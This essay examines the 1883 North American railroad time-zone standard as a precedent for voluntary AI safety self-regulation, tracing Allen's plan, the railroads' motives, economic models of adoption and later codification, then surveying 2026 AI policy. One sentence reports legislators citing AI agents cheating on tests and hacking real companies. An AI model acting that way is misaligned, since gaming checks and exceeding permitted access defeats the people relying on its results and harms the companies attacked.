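# The 1883 railroad time standard as a model for AI self-regulation

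## What did the railroads do in 1883, and why is it compared with AI?

On Sunday, 18 November 1883, most railroads in the United States and Canada switched from about fifty different clock times to five, spaced one hour apart. No federal law required this. An association of railroad managers, the General Time Convention, had agreed on the change in Chicago the month before, and most large cities soon set their own clocks to match. Congress put the zones into federal law thirty-five years later. Some people who work on AI policy now cite the episode as a precedent. They argue that an industry wrote a sensible rule for itself and government eventually adopted it, so perhaps the companies that build AI could do the same for safety.

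### Local time and railroad time

Before 1883 most towns kept local time, setting their clocks by the sun's position over the town. The earth turns one degree every four minutes, so noon comes four minutes later for each degree of longitude west. In the United States a degree of longitude spans about 48 miles (Bartky 1989, *The Adoption of Standard Time*). New York lies at roughly 74 degrees west and Washington at roughly 77, so when it was noon in New York, a Washington clock showed 11:48. The difference from coast to coast was nearly four hours.

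Changing the time at every station would have made a timetable impractical, so each railroad's superintendent picked the local time of one place, usually a big city, and ran all the trains by it. Neighboring lines often picked the same city. In 1849 the New England railroads agreed to use the time of a meridian (a north-south line) two minutes west of Boston. By 1883, according to Bartky's count, 208 of the 316 railroads used the times of eight cities, and the remaining 108 used another forty-one local times.

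That makes forty-nine, though the ABA Journal gives fifty-six for 1883, and *Whose Time is it Anyway?* (Milliken, 2024), a short history for the Law Library of Congress, gives about eighty for the early 1880s. Forty-nine is probably the best figure, since the map that the railroad managers had in front of them when they took up the reform also showed forty-nine times.

The different times met or overlapped at about 300 points. The railroads in New London, Connecticut, used three of them. Stations hung several clocks to keep track, and a traveler who had set a watch at home could not rely on it at the destination.

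### The Chicago plan

Charles Dowd, who ran a women's seminary in Saratoga Springs, New York, published a plan in 1870 to divide the country into four time zones, an hour apart, and have the railroads run on zone time. Several associations of railroad superintendents liked the idea at first but rejected it in 1873 because they did not think the inconvenience of the existing system was serious enough to act on. A decade later William F. Allen, secretary of the General Time Convention and editor of a monthly guide to timetables, proposed a plan to the railroads based on the same principle. He did so partly because he did not want legislatures to choose a time for them.

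Under Allen's plan, the railroads would keep standard time, with one clock time across each wide zone and a whole-hour difference between neighboring zones. To place the zones, he sorted ten of the railroads' most widely used times into an eastern group and a midwestern group, found how far east and west the railroad lines in each group ran, and took the meridian halfway between those limits. The two meridians were almost exactly an hour apart, and the eastern one was within six seconds of the 75th meridian west of Greenwich, which is five hours behind Greenwich time. So Allen based two zones on the 75th and 90th meridians and added three more at one-hour intervals.

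Many accounts mention only four zones, because only four served the United States. These were Eastern, Central, Mountain and Pacific. American Heritage places their middle meridians near Philadelphia, Memphis, Denver and Fresno, respectively. The fifth, the Intercolonial zone, ran an hour ahead of Eastern. The educational website findingDulcinea places it in Atlantic Canada.

Allen put the edges of the zones where trains already changed from one time to another, at the end of a line or division, so that nobody would have trouble drawing up timetables. As a result, the edges did not follow the meridians closely. The Central zone was nearly two hours wide, and the Eastern and Central zones overlapped along the shore of Lake Erie. But the number of places where two times met fell from nearly 300 to about 40.

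The General Time Convention approved the plan at a meeting in St. Louis in April 1883 and directed Allen "to endeavor to secure the acquiescence" of the other railroads. In August he sent a circular and maps to 570 of them and asked each for a decision. At the Chicago meeting on 11 October, he reported that railroads with 79,041 miles of track were in favor. Among the convention's member railroads, 33 voted for the change, two voted against, and two abstained. They chose noon on 18 November because they usually changed their schedules around then.

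The change itself took minutes. The Louisville & Nashville Railroad ordered every train and engine to stop at exactly 10:00 that morning, wherever it was, and stand for eighteen minutes. At 10:18 the staff turned every clock and watch back to 10:00, and the trains went on. In New York, Allen stood on the roof of the Western Union building and heard the bells of St. Paul's strike noon on the old time, then heard Trinity Church ring noon on the new time four minutes later. Writers came to call it the "day of two noons", though only places in the eastern part of each zone had two. Washington, farther west in its zone, moved its clocks forward eight minutes, and Philadelphia left its clocks unchanged.

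Some railroads took longer to switch, including those in Chicago, which changed in December along with the city. By the end of 1884, Allen counted only two railroads that had not switched, both short lines around Pittsburgh. Seventy-eight of the hundred principal American cities had adopted the new time by April 1884, but some places, including Detroit, kept local time.

Congress made the railroads' system of time zones federal law in March 1918 with the Standard Time Act. As Milliken notes, the act also gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, authority over the zones' boundaries.

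### The comparison with AI

Freedman works at Fathom, which promotes private oversight of AI. In *How Fathom’s Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, he compares the time zones to the technical rules of the internet, which engineers also worked out largely among themselves, and stresses that the federal government codified the zones only thirty-five years after the railroads adopted them. He uses this history to argue for private organizations, licensed by a state, that would audit and certify AI companies. A certified company would have a clearer legal position if someone later sued it for negligence.

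That is already much more oversight than the railroads had, since nobody licensed the General Time Convention or audited the railroads' clocks on the public's behalf. Hadfield and Freedman are more guarded about the precedent in a later essay, *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*. They credit the convention with solving "genuine coordination problems" and see a similar opportunity in AI, where the companies understand the technology better than any regulator does and it changes faster than governments can write rules. But they also think that the public should decide which risks it bears, and that an industry governing itself has an obvious conflict of interest.

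The companies being compared to the railroads are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2023, some of them have published safety frameworks that explain which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such frameworks. On 29 September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising independent audits and internal controls. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the accord in *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Londono (2026) read it in much the same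 way and welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. But the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Legislators are also writing rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws, whose sponsors cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The European Union has its AI Act. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported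 that the bill would bring in audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, and Obernolte's office described it as covering companies that spend substantially on AI research and development. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Smith thinks a federal standard could follow (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared the state, European and voluntary approaches in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found rough agreement on the outlines but plenty of disagreement over definitions and scope.

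### Some terms

A voluntary standard is a rule that firms adopt without a legal duty to do so. Mueller and Yoo (2026), legal scholars who favor such standards for AI, want a narrower kind called "voluntary consensus standards", which emerge from an open process with many kinds of participants. The 1883 plan might not qualify. Allen consulted railroad engineers and officials and borrowed from scientists, but the people who voted were managers of the major eastern lines.

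Self-regulation means that an industry writes, and sometimes enforces, rules for its own members. For example, stallholders at a farmers' market regulate themselves if they agree not to resell supermarket vegetables and throw out any seller who does. A government may later codify a private standard or practice by writing it into law. If drivers have always gone down a narrow lane in one direction, the council codifies that practice when it puts up a one-way sign. Congress did much the same with the railroads' time zones in 1918.

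A coordination standard is a rule that each party wants to follow as long as enough others do. Driving on the right is the usual example, since nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else drives on the right. Standard time worked similarly, because once the connecting lines had changed their clocks, a railroad that kept its old time mostly made trouble for itself and its passengers.

A firm that follows a costly safety standard pays for it, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a dry cleaner buys an expensive filter for its fumes. The neighbors get most of the cleaner air, and the shop across the street, which bought no filter, can charge less. Each firm may do better by ignoring the standard even if, and perhaps especially if, all the others follow it.

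Popular accounts of 1883 sometimes blur these two kinds of rule. Freedman writes that train collisions were becoming more frequent under the old system, which makes the time zones sound like a safety measure. Bartky rejects this argument because by the 1870s railroads kept trains apart by telegraphing orders to their crews. Each railroad needed a single time for its own operations, but it did not matter which one. If he is right, the railroads solved a coordination problem, which is weaker evidence of what firms will do when safety costs them money.

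Writers on AI policy also use "pre-empt" in two different senses. The first is acting voluntarily so that government will not legislate, which is more clearly called forestalling. The second is federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law regardless of what the industry has done.

In Bartky's account, the railroads "forestalled" federal action on time for over thirty years, and federal law "preempted" the remaining state and local time statutes in 1967. In AI policy, "preemption" often refers to both forestalling laws and overriding them. Hadfield and Freedman mean forestalling when they warn of a "preemption problem" in which voluntary rules reduce political support for binding ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) is about federal preemption, in this case a draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state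 laws on AI development for three years. A company might well want both a voluntary code that forestalls federal regulation and a federal law that preempts state regulation.

The comparison raises two questions. Does the railroad case apply to AI, where the rules concern dangerous capabilities and the firms are racing one another? And what distinguishes self-regulation that ends up serving the public from self-regulation that only prevents legislation?

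## Did the railroads act to keep government out?

The railroads acted partly to keep government out. Fear of legislation is probably the best explanation for why they adopted time zones in 1883, ten years after turning down almost the same plan. But the threat was not very strong, especially in Congress, and most of the evidence that it influenced anyone comes from William F. Allen, the General Time Convention's secretary.

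### Three explanations

Popular histories usually say that the railroads wanted to end confusing timetables and train crashes. Harvard Gazette's *America's first time zone* (2011), for example, says that New England's railroads had to keep a common time after a collision killed 14 people because of a "reckless conductor and a faulty watch". But that crash happened in 1853, four years after those railroads had agreed on a common time and thirty years before the time zones. Standard time would not have corrected a faulty watch either.

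Bartky rejects the safety argument and also thinks the railroads did not need time zones for their timetables. From the 1850s, superintendents plotted the path of every train on a chart, so that two trains heading toward each other would meet only where one could wait on a siding. This worked with any standard of time, as long as the whole railroad used the same one. As for confused passengers, Bartky found no more than seven letters and editorials about travelers' problems in the New York Times between 1860 and 1875. The railroad industry printed fewer than ten comments on uniform time in twenty-seven years, while the network grew about tenfold.

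No government ordered the change, but government was involved. FEE's *It Wasn't Government that Fixed Your Clock* (2002), an article from a free-market foundation, credits private enterprise and says that "Government was not part of the picture at all." Yet Cleveland Abbe, who put uniform time on the railroads' agenda, was a federal scientist, and one state had already passed a law on timekeeping. On 18 November, a signal from the Naval Observatory also triggered New York's time ball, a large ball that dropped down a pole to mark noon.

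American Heritage's *They Didn't Know What Time It Was* describes a Congress afraid of voters who were attached to local time, and railroads that got tired of waiting for it to act. If that account is right, the railroads acted because government would not, rather than to keep it out.

Bartky argues instead that the railroads acted to forestall a law, and the economist White (2005) calls this their "primary motivation" in *The Economics of Time Zones*. He points out that plans for time zones had circulated since 1870, but the railroads took no interest until they faced the prospect of somebody else choosing a standard that did not suit them. By moving first, they could draw the boundaries to fit their existing lines. White thinks this mattered much more to them than simpler timetables, though he gives no figures for either benefit. Milliken also writes that the companies feared government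 intervention would cut into their profits, but she does not quote a railroad manager saying so.

### The plan the railroads turned down

Charles Dowd, the seminary principal who published the first time zone plan, wanted to help passengers. He first thought of running all the railroads on Washington time while each town kept its own local time. But he calculated the difference between the two for about 8,000 places on 500 lines, and some differences were nearly four hours. Letters from railroad managers convinced him that anything over an hour was unworkable, so he divided the country into sections an hour apart. By 1873 he had based them on Greenwich time, as Allen later did.

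According to Colby College's *Radio Script #755*, one objection was that many railroads crossed Dowd's zone boundaries and each wanted a single time for its whole system. Bartky notes that Dowd's map already dealt with this by carrying one zone's time to the end of the line, though Dowd never thought to mention it.

The railroad associations gave other reasons when they rejected Dowd's plan. They said most passengers traveled only short distances, and they put the question off until "it more clearly appears that the public interest calls for it". Ten years later the railroads accepted Allen's plan, which Bartky calls identical in principle. The main difference was that Dowd wanted towns to keep local time, while Allen expected them to give it up, which if anything made Allen's plan harder to get adopted.

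White points to the rate wars that followed the American financial panic of 1873, which probably help explain why nobody revived the plan in the 1870s. They broke out on and off until 1882, so the railroads may have returned to the subject in 1883 partly because relations between them had improved. American Heritage blames the depression of 1873 for the plan's rejection, but the New York Times reported that decision on 15 May, and the American panic did not begin until September.

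A proposal to force the railroads onto a standard time did not get them to act, either. *American Railroad Time*, an 1872 paper, argued that every railroad in the country should eventually be required to run its trains on the time of the 90th meridian. The associations still turned Dowd down the next year.

### Abbe's campaign

On 7 April 1874 people from Maine to Dakota saw an unusually bright aurora. Abbe, who ran weather forecasting for the federal Signal Service, collected reports from twenty of its offices and eighty volunteers and tried to calculate the aurora's height. He needed to compare what people in different places had seen at the same moment, but many observers did not say which time they were using, and some had taken the time from a railroad clock.

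In May 1875 Abbe wrote to the American Metrological Society, a group of educators and government scientists who promoted uniform standards of measurement. The society put him in charge of a committee. Its 1879 report recommended five standard times for North America, an hour apart, as a step toward a single time for the whole United States. Abbe planned to have the railroad and telegraph companies make a start and then "hammer away at our national congress".

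The society's president, Frederick Barnard, described a similar strategy in an 1881 speech, which the American Society of Civil Engineers later included in its March 1882 circular, *Standard Time for the United States of America, Canada and Mexico*. He expected to succeed partly through voluntary action by the transportation companies, partly with help from cities and chambers of commerce, and partly through local legislation. So the scientists wanted both voluntary adoption and law.

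Progress was slow. The 1879 report proposed Allen as a member of the society, but apparently nobody sent him the invitation. Abbe sent the report to the General Time Convention in September 1881, and the members handed it to Allen at their October meeting. White says they otherwise ignored the scientists' proposals. Allen found out about the invitation by accident that December. One railroad executive told him that local time had such a hold on people that even the railroads, "the greatest power in the land", could not change it.

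### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut made New York City's local time the state standard in 1881 and required railroads to display it in their stations. The director of Yale's time service had persuaded the legislature to do this because he wanted more revenue for his observatory.

Accounts differ on how strict the law was. Barnard said it made New York time compulsory for every transportation company in the state. But the railroads that ran on Boston time, about twelve minutes ahead of New York, did not comply. Bartky writes that the state's railroad commissioners were still threatening compulsory legislation in early 1883, though they worded their warning politely, hoping the companies would "find it for their interest" to conform to the legal time soon.

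A bill from the Naval Observatory came before the House in December 1881. It would have put time balls on customs houses in the ports. Bartky writes that it also made Washington time the standard for official uses and required railroads to print that time in their schedules and display it. White writes that the time balls would have marked local noon, so Congress would have endorsed the existing patchwork of local times. Bartky, who cites the House report on the bill, is probably more reliable, but either version of the bill would have been a nuisance for the railroads.

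The bill was also part of a dispute between the Observatory and Abbe's Signal Service, which wanted to run its own time balls. Western Union was allied with the Observatory, whose time signals it received free and sold to cities. A committee approved the bill, but it died on the House floor in July 1882.

White believes the railroads still worried that the bill would return. He cites an October 1883 speech to the General Time Convention in which Lieutenant E. K. Moore of the Navy said that the bill had failed only for lack of time and that he had "no doubt" its originator would reintroduce it. But by then, railroads with about 79,000 miles of track had already told Allen that they favored his plan, so the speech cannot have persuaded them.

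Congress did pass one law on the subject, in August 1882. It authorized the president to call an international conference on a common prime meridian, the line from which every country would count longitude and time. Abbe had drafted the resolution. But the conference could only recommend a meridian, and the State Department did not send invitations until December 1883, after the railroads had changed their clocks.

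The act may have mattered more as a sign that governments were taking an interest. Bartky thinks that by the middle of 1882 any observer would have expected a uniform time system within a few years. When the conference finally met in October 1884, Allen attended and urged it not to change the railroads' new meridians.

### What Allen said

Allen joined the Metrological Society after learning of his nomination, and heard there what the scientists and federal agencies were doing. From January 1882 he wrote about uniform time in almost every issue of the timetable guide he edited. A rate war among the General Time Convention's members stopped it from meeting in April 1882, and those who came in October talked about disbanding. Allen persuaded them to meet again in April 1883 to hear a report on standard time.

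In that report he repeated the Connecticut commissioners' warning. He argued that the railroads should settle the question "among ourselves" rather than leave it to the "infinite wisdom" of the state legislatures. He told the members that if his plan was best for their lines, they should adopt it whether or not it suited the "whims" of the people who ran those legislatures.

On 4 October 1883, a week before the vote in Chicago, Allen wrote to the president of the Michigan Central Railroad that Congress was unlikely to pass any law the railroads would find as acceptable as their own plan. According to White, Allen also said in this letter that he feared "nothing short of Congressional action" would bring about uniformity. White takes this to mean that Allen doubted whether enough cities would follow the railroads. The remark makes it seem less likely that Allen was rushing to act before Congress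 did, though he could have disliked the idea of a law and still suspected that nothing else would work.

These are the most direct statements of motive that Bartky or White quotes, and they all come from one person, Allen. His opinion counts for more than most because he drew up the plan and canvassed the other railroads. Linda Hall Library's *A Brief History of the Pacific Railway* suggests that interest in time standards would probably have faded without him. But he was also trying to persuade a roomful of railroad managers, and criticizing legislatures was an easy way to appeal to them. Farming states had passed laws to control railroad rates, and many in the industry felt under siege.

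Bartky thinks Allen meant what he said, though Allen probably did not recognize how little clocks had to do with rates and revenue. The other managers' views are much less clear, because neither historian quotes any of the thirty-three railroads that voted for the plan on why they did so. They may simply have seen that the plan would be easy to adopt, since Allen had promised them it would cause no practical difficulty with timetables.

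### Railroad men who did not mind a law

Others in the industry did not much mind government involvement. In 1882 *The Railway Age*, a trade journal, called the Metrological Society's petition to Congress a "movement in the right direction". The trade press often welcomed what state railroad commissioners said on technical matters, even when it included a threat. Ohio's commissioner, for instance, wanted the railroads to agree on uniform signals and thought the law should enforce them if the railroads did not adopt them voluntarily.

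The civil engineers' circular is perhaps better evidence, because railroad officials helped run the committee behind it. Its chairman was Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer who was campaigning for a worldwide system of time. Three of the other six members held senior posts at railroads, including the Pennsylvania and the New York Central. The society planned to invite the state governments, Canada, Mexico and the federal departments to a convention in Washington to choose a time system. In a paper printed with the circular, Fleming proposed that government establish and maintain the new standards.

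The circular also asked railroad men, scientists and others for their views. According to the British Society for the History of Mathematics' *Time Zones II*, the railroads acted because the replies showed a clear consensus. That would explain the timing without any threat from government.

But the consensus was not very clear. Among the hundred or so people who replied, the directors of the private observatories favored several zones, but the Naval Observatory still wanted Washington time and the Signal Service wanted a single time for the whole country. Simon Newcomb, a leading government astronomer, favored zones but saw no more reason to consider Europe than to consider the inhabitants of Mars. And even a real consensus would not explain why the railroads settled the question themselves when the engineers had proposed a convention that included governments.

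### How strong was the threat?

The threat of state regulation was real but small. Connecticut already had a law on time, and if other states had passed similar laws setting different times, a railroad crossing several of them would have had to display a different legal time in each. But neither Bartky nor White names a second state that was about to legislate.

The threat from Congress was weaker still, since the Navy's bill had failed and the conference could only make recommendations. According to American Heritage, congressmen had resisted time measures for years because they feared the reaction at home. An 1882 Senate report, which White himself quotes, compared changing local time by edict to imposing a new system of weights, measures and money.

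White's phrase "primary motivation" therefore seems too strong. The evidence better fits Bartky's account, in which one unusually well-placed man expected legislation, did not want it, and got a mostly uninterested industry to act. It is hard to know whether legislation was coming, because the railroads' success removed much of the reason for it. Connecticut, for example, changed its statute to match the new time.

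The laws the railroads were avoiding, the Connecticut statute and the Navy's bill, would have made them hang up different clocks and perhaps print different timetables. Neither would have limited the harm a railroad could do to its passengers or workers. The railroads also gave up little to avoid these laws. Those whose time would change by ten minutes or less planned to reset their clocks without changing their schedules.

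The episode is decent evidence that a mild threat can get an industry to agree on something cheap. Safer brakes and couplers cost the railroads a lot of money, and Congress eventually had to pass a law to require them.

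## Why did a private time standard spread without a law?

The General Time Convention had no power to set the time for cities or for most railroads. The 33 railroads that voted for the change in Chicago ran 27,781 miles of track, about a quarter of the country's total. Yet by the end of 1884 nearly every railroad and most large cities kept the new time. Allen had made the change easy, and he had persuaded enough railroads and cities to switch on the same date that the rest could expect others to switch with them. After switching, they had no reason to return to their old times.

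### Keeping the change small

Allen built his zones around times that the railroads already used. About 80 percent of the railroads fell into his eastern and midwestern groups, and because he took the middle of each group, most big cities were already within a few minutes of the new time. According to Bartky's list, clocks went back four minutes in New York and nine in Chicago, and did not change in New Orleans or Denver.

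Bartky says Philadelphia did nothing either, but the New York Times reported at the time that the city's clocks went forward 36 seconds (reprinted on the history-teaching website History Matters as *The Times Reports on "the Day of Two Noons"*). A crowd outside Independence Hall stared at the clock for half an hour and could not see any change. In New York, people gathered at jewelers' windows, and the paper noted "a universal expression of disgust" when they learned that the change only meant stopping the clock for four minutes.

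The railroads cared less about which meridians Allen chose than about where their trains would change time. At Pittsburgh, for example, the Pennsylvania Railroad had long switched from Philadelphia time to Columbus time between two of its divisions, so Allen made the Eastern and Central zones meet there. Crews still reset their watches there, but by an hour instead of about half an hour.

White slightly overstates the case in writing that no railroad would have to reprint its schedules under this plan. Allen prepared conversion tables for the lines whose schedules did change, and the Times expected the railroads to issue new timetables the next day. But the railroads usually introduced their winter schedules on that date anyway, so the extra printing probably cost them little.

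Allen's use of Greenwich also helped. If he had based the Eastern zone on New York's time, Boston and Philadelphia would have had to adopt a rival city's time. Bartky thinks the Greenwich meridians removed that problem completely, and they also won over the scientists, whose help Allen later needed with the cities. The Times, however, suggested that Chicago was holding out "perhaps because the Chicago meridian was not selected". Another explanation it reported, which Lasker quotes in *Standard Time Had a Rough Time in Bangor*, was that some clerks at Chicago's City Hall thought slower clocks would make them work longer.

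Allen was willing to change the plan when a railroad objected. To get the last railroads to agree, he extended the Pacific zone east to El Paso, so three time zones met in west Texas.

The change was much bigger at the edges of the zones. Standard time ran up to 38 minutes ahead of local time in the Eastern zone and up to 66 minutes ahead in the Central zone, although Allen had told the railroads that the difference would be about thirty minutes at most. Most of the towns that refused standard time were near a zone boundary.

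### Lining up the railroads and the cities

Even after the convention approved Allen's plan in April 1883, several railroads worried that the public would reject it. According to White, many members would commit only if they expected the cities they served to adopt it too.

Bartky counts 79,041 miles of track in favor by 11 October, about 70 percent of the network. White gives 78,000 of the country's roughly 113,000 miles, but describes this as the mileage of railroads that had replied, most of it in favor. Bartky's figure is probably better, because it is more exact and he says it counts only supporters.

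Support kept growing after the vote. By 7 November, railroads with about 100,000 miles of track had pledged to switch. The rest, with about 13,000 miles, had no objection to standard time but did not want to adopt it alone, so they said they would conform if the others did.

The cities were harder, because the railroads had no authority over them. But most people took their time from a public clock or a time ball, so Allen could reach them by persuading the handful of officials, observatories and telegraph companies that controlled those. In New York, James Hamblet of Western Union stopped the pendulum of a single clock for 3 minutes and 58.38 seconds, and the connected instruments in jewelers' shops across the city stopped ticking too.

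So Allen needed Western Union, which made good money selling New York its local time and might well have resisted. Charles Pugh, a vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad, told Allen he would arrange "some little pressure" on the telegraph company's managers. Western Union soon agreed to drop its time ball at the new noon. White, who takes the story from the historian Michael O'Malley, does not say what the pressure was.

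Boston had to move its clocks by almost sixteen minutes, and the northeastern railroads would accept the new time only if the city did. White says a number of New England lines also made their agreement depend on Harvard's observatory, which controlled the time ball. The observatory agreed, and its astronomers helped persuade the city government. A committee of the City Council then wrote a long report in favor of the change, and the council endorsed it.

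The Harvard College Observatory announced that from 18 November its telegraph time signals would come 15 minutes and 44.5 seconds later than before (The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard College Observatory*). The people in charge of Boston's public clocks set them by these signals. That day, the observatory's director, Edward Pickering, watched through a telescope as the time ball fell in Boston and the city's fire bells struck.

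The railroads concentrated on the largest East Coast cities, and whenever one of these cities announced that it would switch, they made sure the undecided ones heard about it. White calls the record of why particular cities agreed "suggestive but incomplete". Some probably wanted the change for their own benefit, especially those where several railroads kept conflicting times. Others may have given in to lobbying.

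### White's model of adoption

White uses a simple model to explain why all this persuasion was necessary. Suppose each city decides for itself whether to adopt the new time. Its payoff from adopting, compared with keeping local time, is

V(n) = nα − c

where n is the number of other cities that adopt, α is what the city gains from each of them, and c is the one-time cost of switching. If nobody else adopts, the payoff is −c, so no city wants to be the only one.

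If α = 1 and c = 3, a city that switches alone loses 3. It loses 1 if two others have switched, breaks even if three have, and gains if more than three have. If there are ten cities and all of them switch, each gains 9 − 3 = 6. But if all ten are on local time, none will switch first, so they can be stuck there even though each would prefer that they all switched.

A city needs to see c/α other adopters before it adopts the standard. Allen's design made c small, so fewer cities had to go first. If c is 0.5 instead of 3, one other adopter is enough.

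White also allows α and c to differ from city to city, which makes a bandwagon possible. Suppose α is still 1, and five cities have switching costs of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. None of them would switch first. But if a sixth city is certain to switch, the city with a cost of 0.5 gains by joining it, since 1 − 0.5 is positive. That makes two adopters, which is enough for the city with a cost of 1.5, and so on up to the city with a cost of 4.5, which switches only once the other five have.

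The model counts every city equally, though a shopkeeper in Newark surely cared more about New York's clocks than about a small Ohio town's. That is probably one reason the railroads focused on persuading the big cities. The model also leaves out the railroads. Once the trains through a town ran on standard time, the town gained something by switching even if no other town had.

### Announcements and expectations

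A city had reason to switch only if it expected the others to switch. Allen therefore had to convince each city that the others would. White argues that the cities' public announcements did this, even though they were not binding.

In a simple model, two cities each choose whether to switch from local time to the new standard. Each gains 1 if both switch, but switching lowers a city's payoff by 0.4. If both switch, each ends up with 0.6. A city that switches alone loses 0.4, and a city that stays on local time gets 0. Before they choose, one of the cities can announce that it will switch, which lowers its payoff by 0.1.

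If that city announces a switch and then keeps local time, its payoff is −0.1, compared with 0 if it had said nothing. An announcement therefore makes sense only if the city intends to switch and thinks the other will follow. The second city can work this out, so it expects the first to switch and does better by switching too. The first city's payoff is then 0.5, which is less than if both had switched without an announcement but much better than if it had stayed on local time.

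Publishing a notice was easy. White thinks a city risked more if it announced the change and then backed out, because its officials would have taken the blame for the confusion. The argument still holds, since a city that means to back out still has a reason to keep quiet.

It seems unlikely that many aldermen reasoned quite this way, and White does not quote one who did. A city council that read about Boston's plans in the newspaper could simply have believed them. Announced plans could also fall through. Bangor's City Council voted unanimously for standard time on 6 November, and the mayor vetoed it six days later. But White is basically right that a city that had published the date and its reasons was more likely to follow through than one that had privately told Allen it liked the idea.

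### Why everyone moved on one date

Standard time might still have spread if many cities had waited to see how the change went elsewhere. White thinks a single date mattered because the railroads feared legislation. If a legislature had picked a different standard while only a few cities were using the railroads' time, that standard could have spread instead.

The same model shows why. Again let α = 1 and c = 3, and suppose only four cities have adopted the railroads' time when a state orders ten others to use a different standard. A city still on local time would gain 4 − 3 = 1 by joining the railroads' system and 10 − 3 = 7 by joining the state's. If seventy cities were already on the railroads' time, it would gain 67 by joining them and still only 7 by joining the state's system. Economists call this the installed-base effect.

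White points out that no state passed a law incompatible with the railroads' system after 1883. This fits his argument but is fairly weak evidence, because it is not clear that any state besides Connecticut would have legislated. Allen understood the advantage of having a standard already in use. When he asked the 1884 conference to leave the railroads' meridians alone, he pointed out that most people along the lines had already adopted them and that changing them again would take legislation that was very hard to get.

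As Bartky recounts, Britain's railways converted to a single time one by one during the 1840s, without a common date, and the towns along each line followed. By 1855, 98 percent of the country's public clocks showed Greenwich time, though it did not become the legal time until 1880. So private adoption can be gradual and still succeed. But Britain is narrow enough for one time to serve the whole country, and Greenwich was probably the obvious choice. In the United States, several federal agencies and one state legislature had each backed a different time.

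The American railroads did not all switch at once either. Bartky found that a few in the Northeast had changed on 7 October, before the convention voted. The Times nevertheless called the New York Central, which changed at ten o'clock on the morning of the main switch, the first railroad in the country to adopt the new standard.

### How many switched?

Historians give several figures for how far standard time had spread, and they look more contradictory than they are.

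| Date | Railroads or cities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 1883 | Railroads with 79,041 miles of track in favor | Bartky |
| 7 November 1883 | Railroads with about 100,000 miles pledged | White |
| 18 November 1883 | 70 of the 100 principal cities using the new time | White |
| April 1884 | 78 of the 100 principal cities | Bartky |
| About November 1884 | 85 percent of towns with more than 10,000 people | White, citing Derek Howse |
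| December 1884 | All railroads except two short lines | Bartky |

The rise from 70 cities to 78 would make sense if Chicago and a few others joined over the winter. The 85 percent figure is for a later date and includes smaller towns, so it is compatible with the city counts but cannot be combined with them to show a single trend.

They also measure what cities did officially, which sometimes differed from what people did. Bangor counts as a city that refused, though Lasker found that its trains, post office and banks all ran on standard time.

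Two broader claims fit these numbers less well. White writes that the vast majority of Americans abandoned local time on a single day, but thirty of the hundred largest cities, including Chicago, did not switch that day. In October 1884 Allen boasted that his system governed the lives of "at least fifty million people", but the 1880 census had counted only about that many in the whole country.

### Was it the low cost or the coordination?

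White and Bartky emphasize different reasons for the plan's success. White thinks the hard part was getting cities to expect one another to switch. Bartky thinks standard time succeeded at once because people in almost all large cities could not notice the difference.

Bartky's explanation probably accounts for more of what happened. Opposition was concentrated where the clocks moved furthest, and cities like Denver and New Orleans had nothing to lose by agreeing. When switching causes almost no disruption, nearly any sign that others will switch is enough to persuade a city. White's explanation seems more useful for Boston, where the change was large enough to notice and the railroads, the city and the observatory were all waiting on one another. White's model can explain both cases because it lets the disruption differ from city to city.

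White presents the episode as evidence against the view that a society can get permanently locked into an inferior standard. But he also lists cases in which private parties failed to agree. American regulators imposed one design for attaching infant car seats because manufacturers had not settled on one, and incompatible types of 56K modem multiplied until an official standards body stepped in. So firms do not always agree on a standard, even when one would help them all. The railroads had the advantage of an association that already coordinated schedules and a secretary willing to write to 570 companies.

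### Why nobody had to enforce it

Neither White nor Bartky mentions any fine or inspection to keep railroads on the new time. There was little need for one, because going back would have hurt whoever did it. In the ten-city example, a city that returns to local time after everyone has switched loses the 9 it was gaining from the others, and another 3 if changing its clocks back is as much trouble as the first change was.

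A holdout also did little harm to places that had adopted the standard. People in Bangor had to say which time they meant when they made an appointment, but travelers elsewhere could ignore the matter. The Railroad Gazette predicted that Bangor would eventually adopt the standard, and said that if it did not, "it matters little to the rest of the world."

The same railroads had far more trouble keeping their agreements about money. The big eastern lines in the General Time Convention had been trying to share revenue through a voluntary pool, yet rate wars kept breaking out because a railroad could take traffic from its partners by quietly cutting its rates. A railroad had no such reason to break the time agreement, since keeping its old time would only have confused its own passengers.

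## How did railroad time become law, and what did the law change?

Standard time became law gradually, through state legislatures, city councils and an act for Washington, D.C., before Congress passed a national law in 1918. Congress passed that law mainly to save fuel by moving the clocks forward in summer. It kept the railroads' hour-wide zones but let the Interstate Commerce Commission set their boundaries, and the commission moved many of them to suit people other than the railroads.

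### Washington's eight minutes

On 24 October 1883 the Secretary of the Navy asked the Attorney General, Benjamin Brewster, whether Washington could adopt the time of the 75th meridian when the new railroad time started on 18 November. This would change the city's clocks by eight minutes and twelve seconds. In a reply published in *Official Opinions of the Attorneys-General of the United States*, Brewster said that only Congress could make the change.

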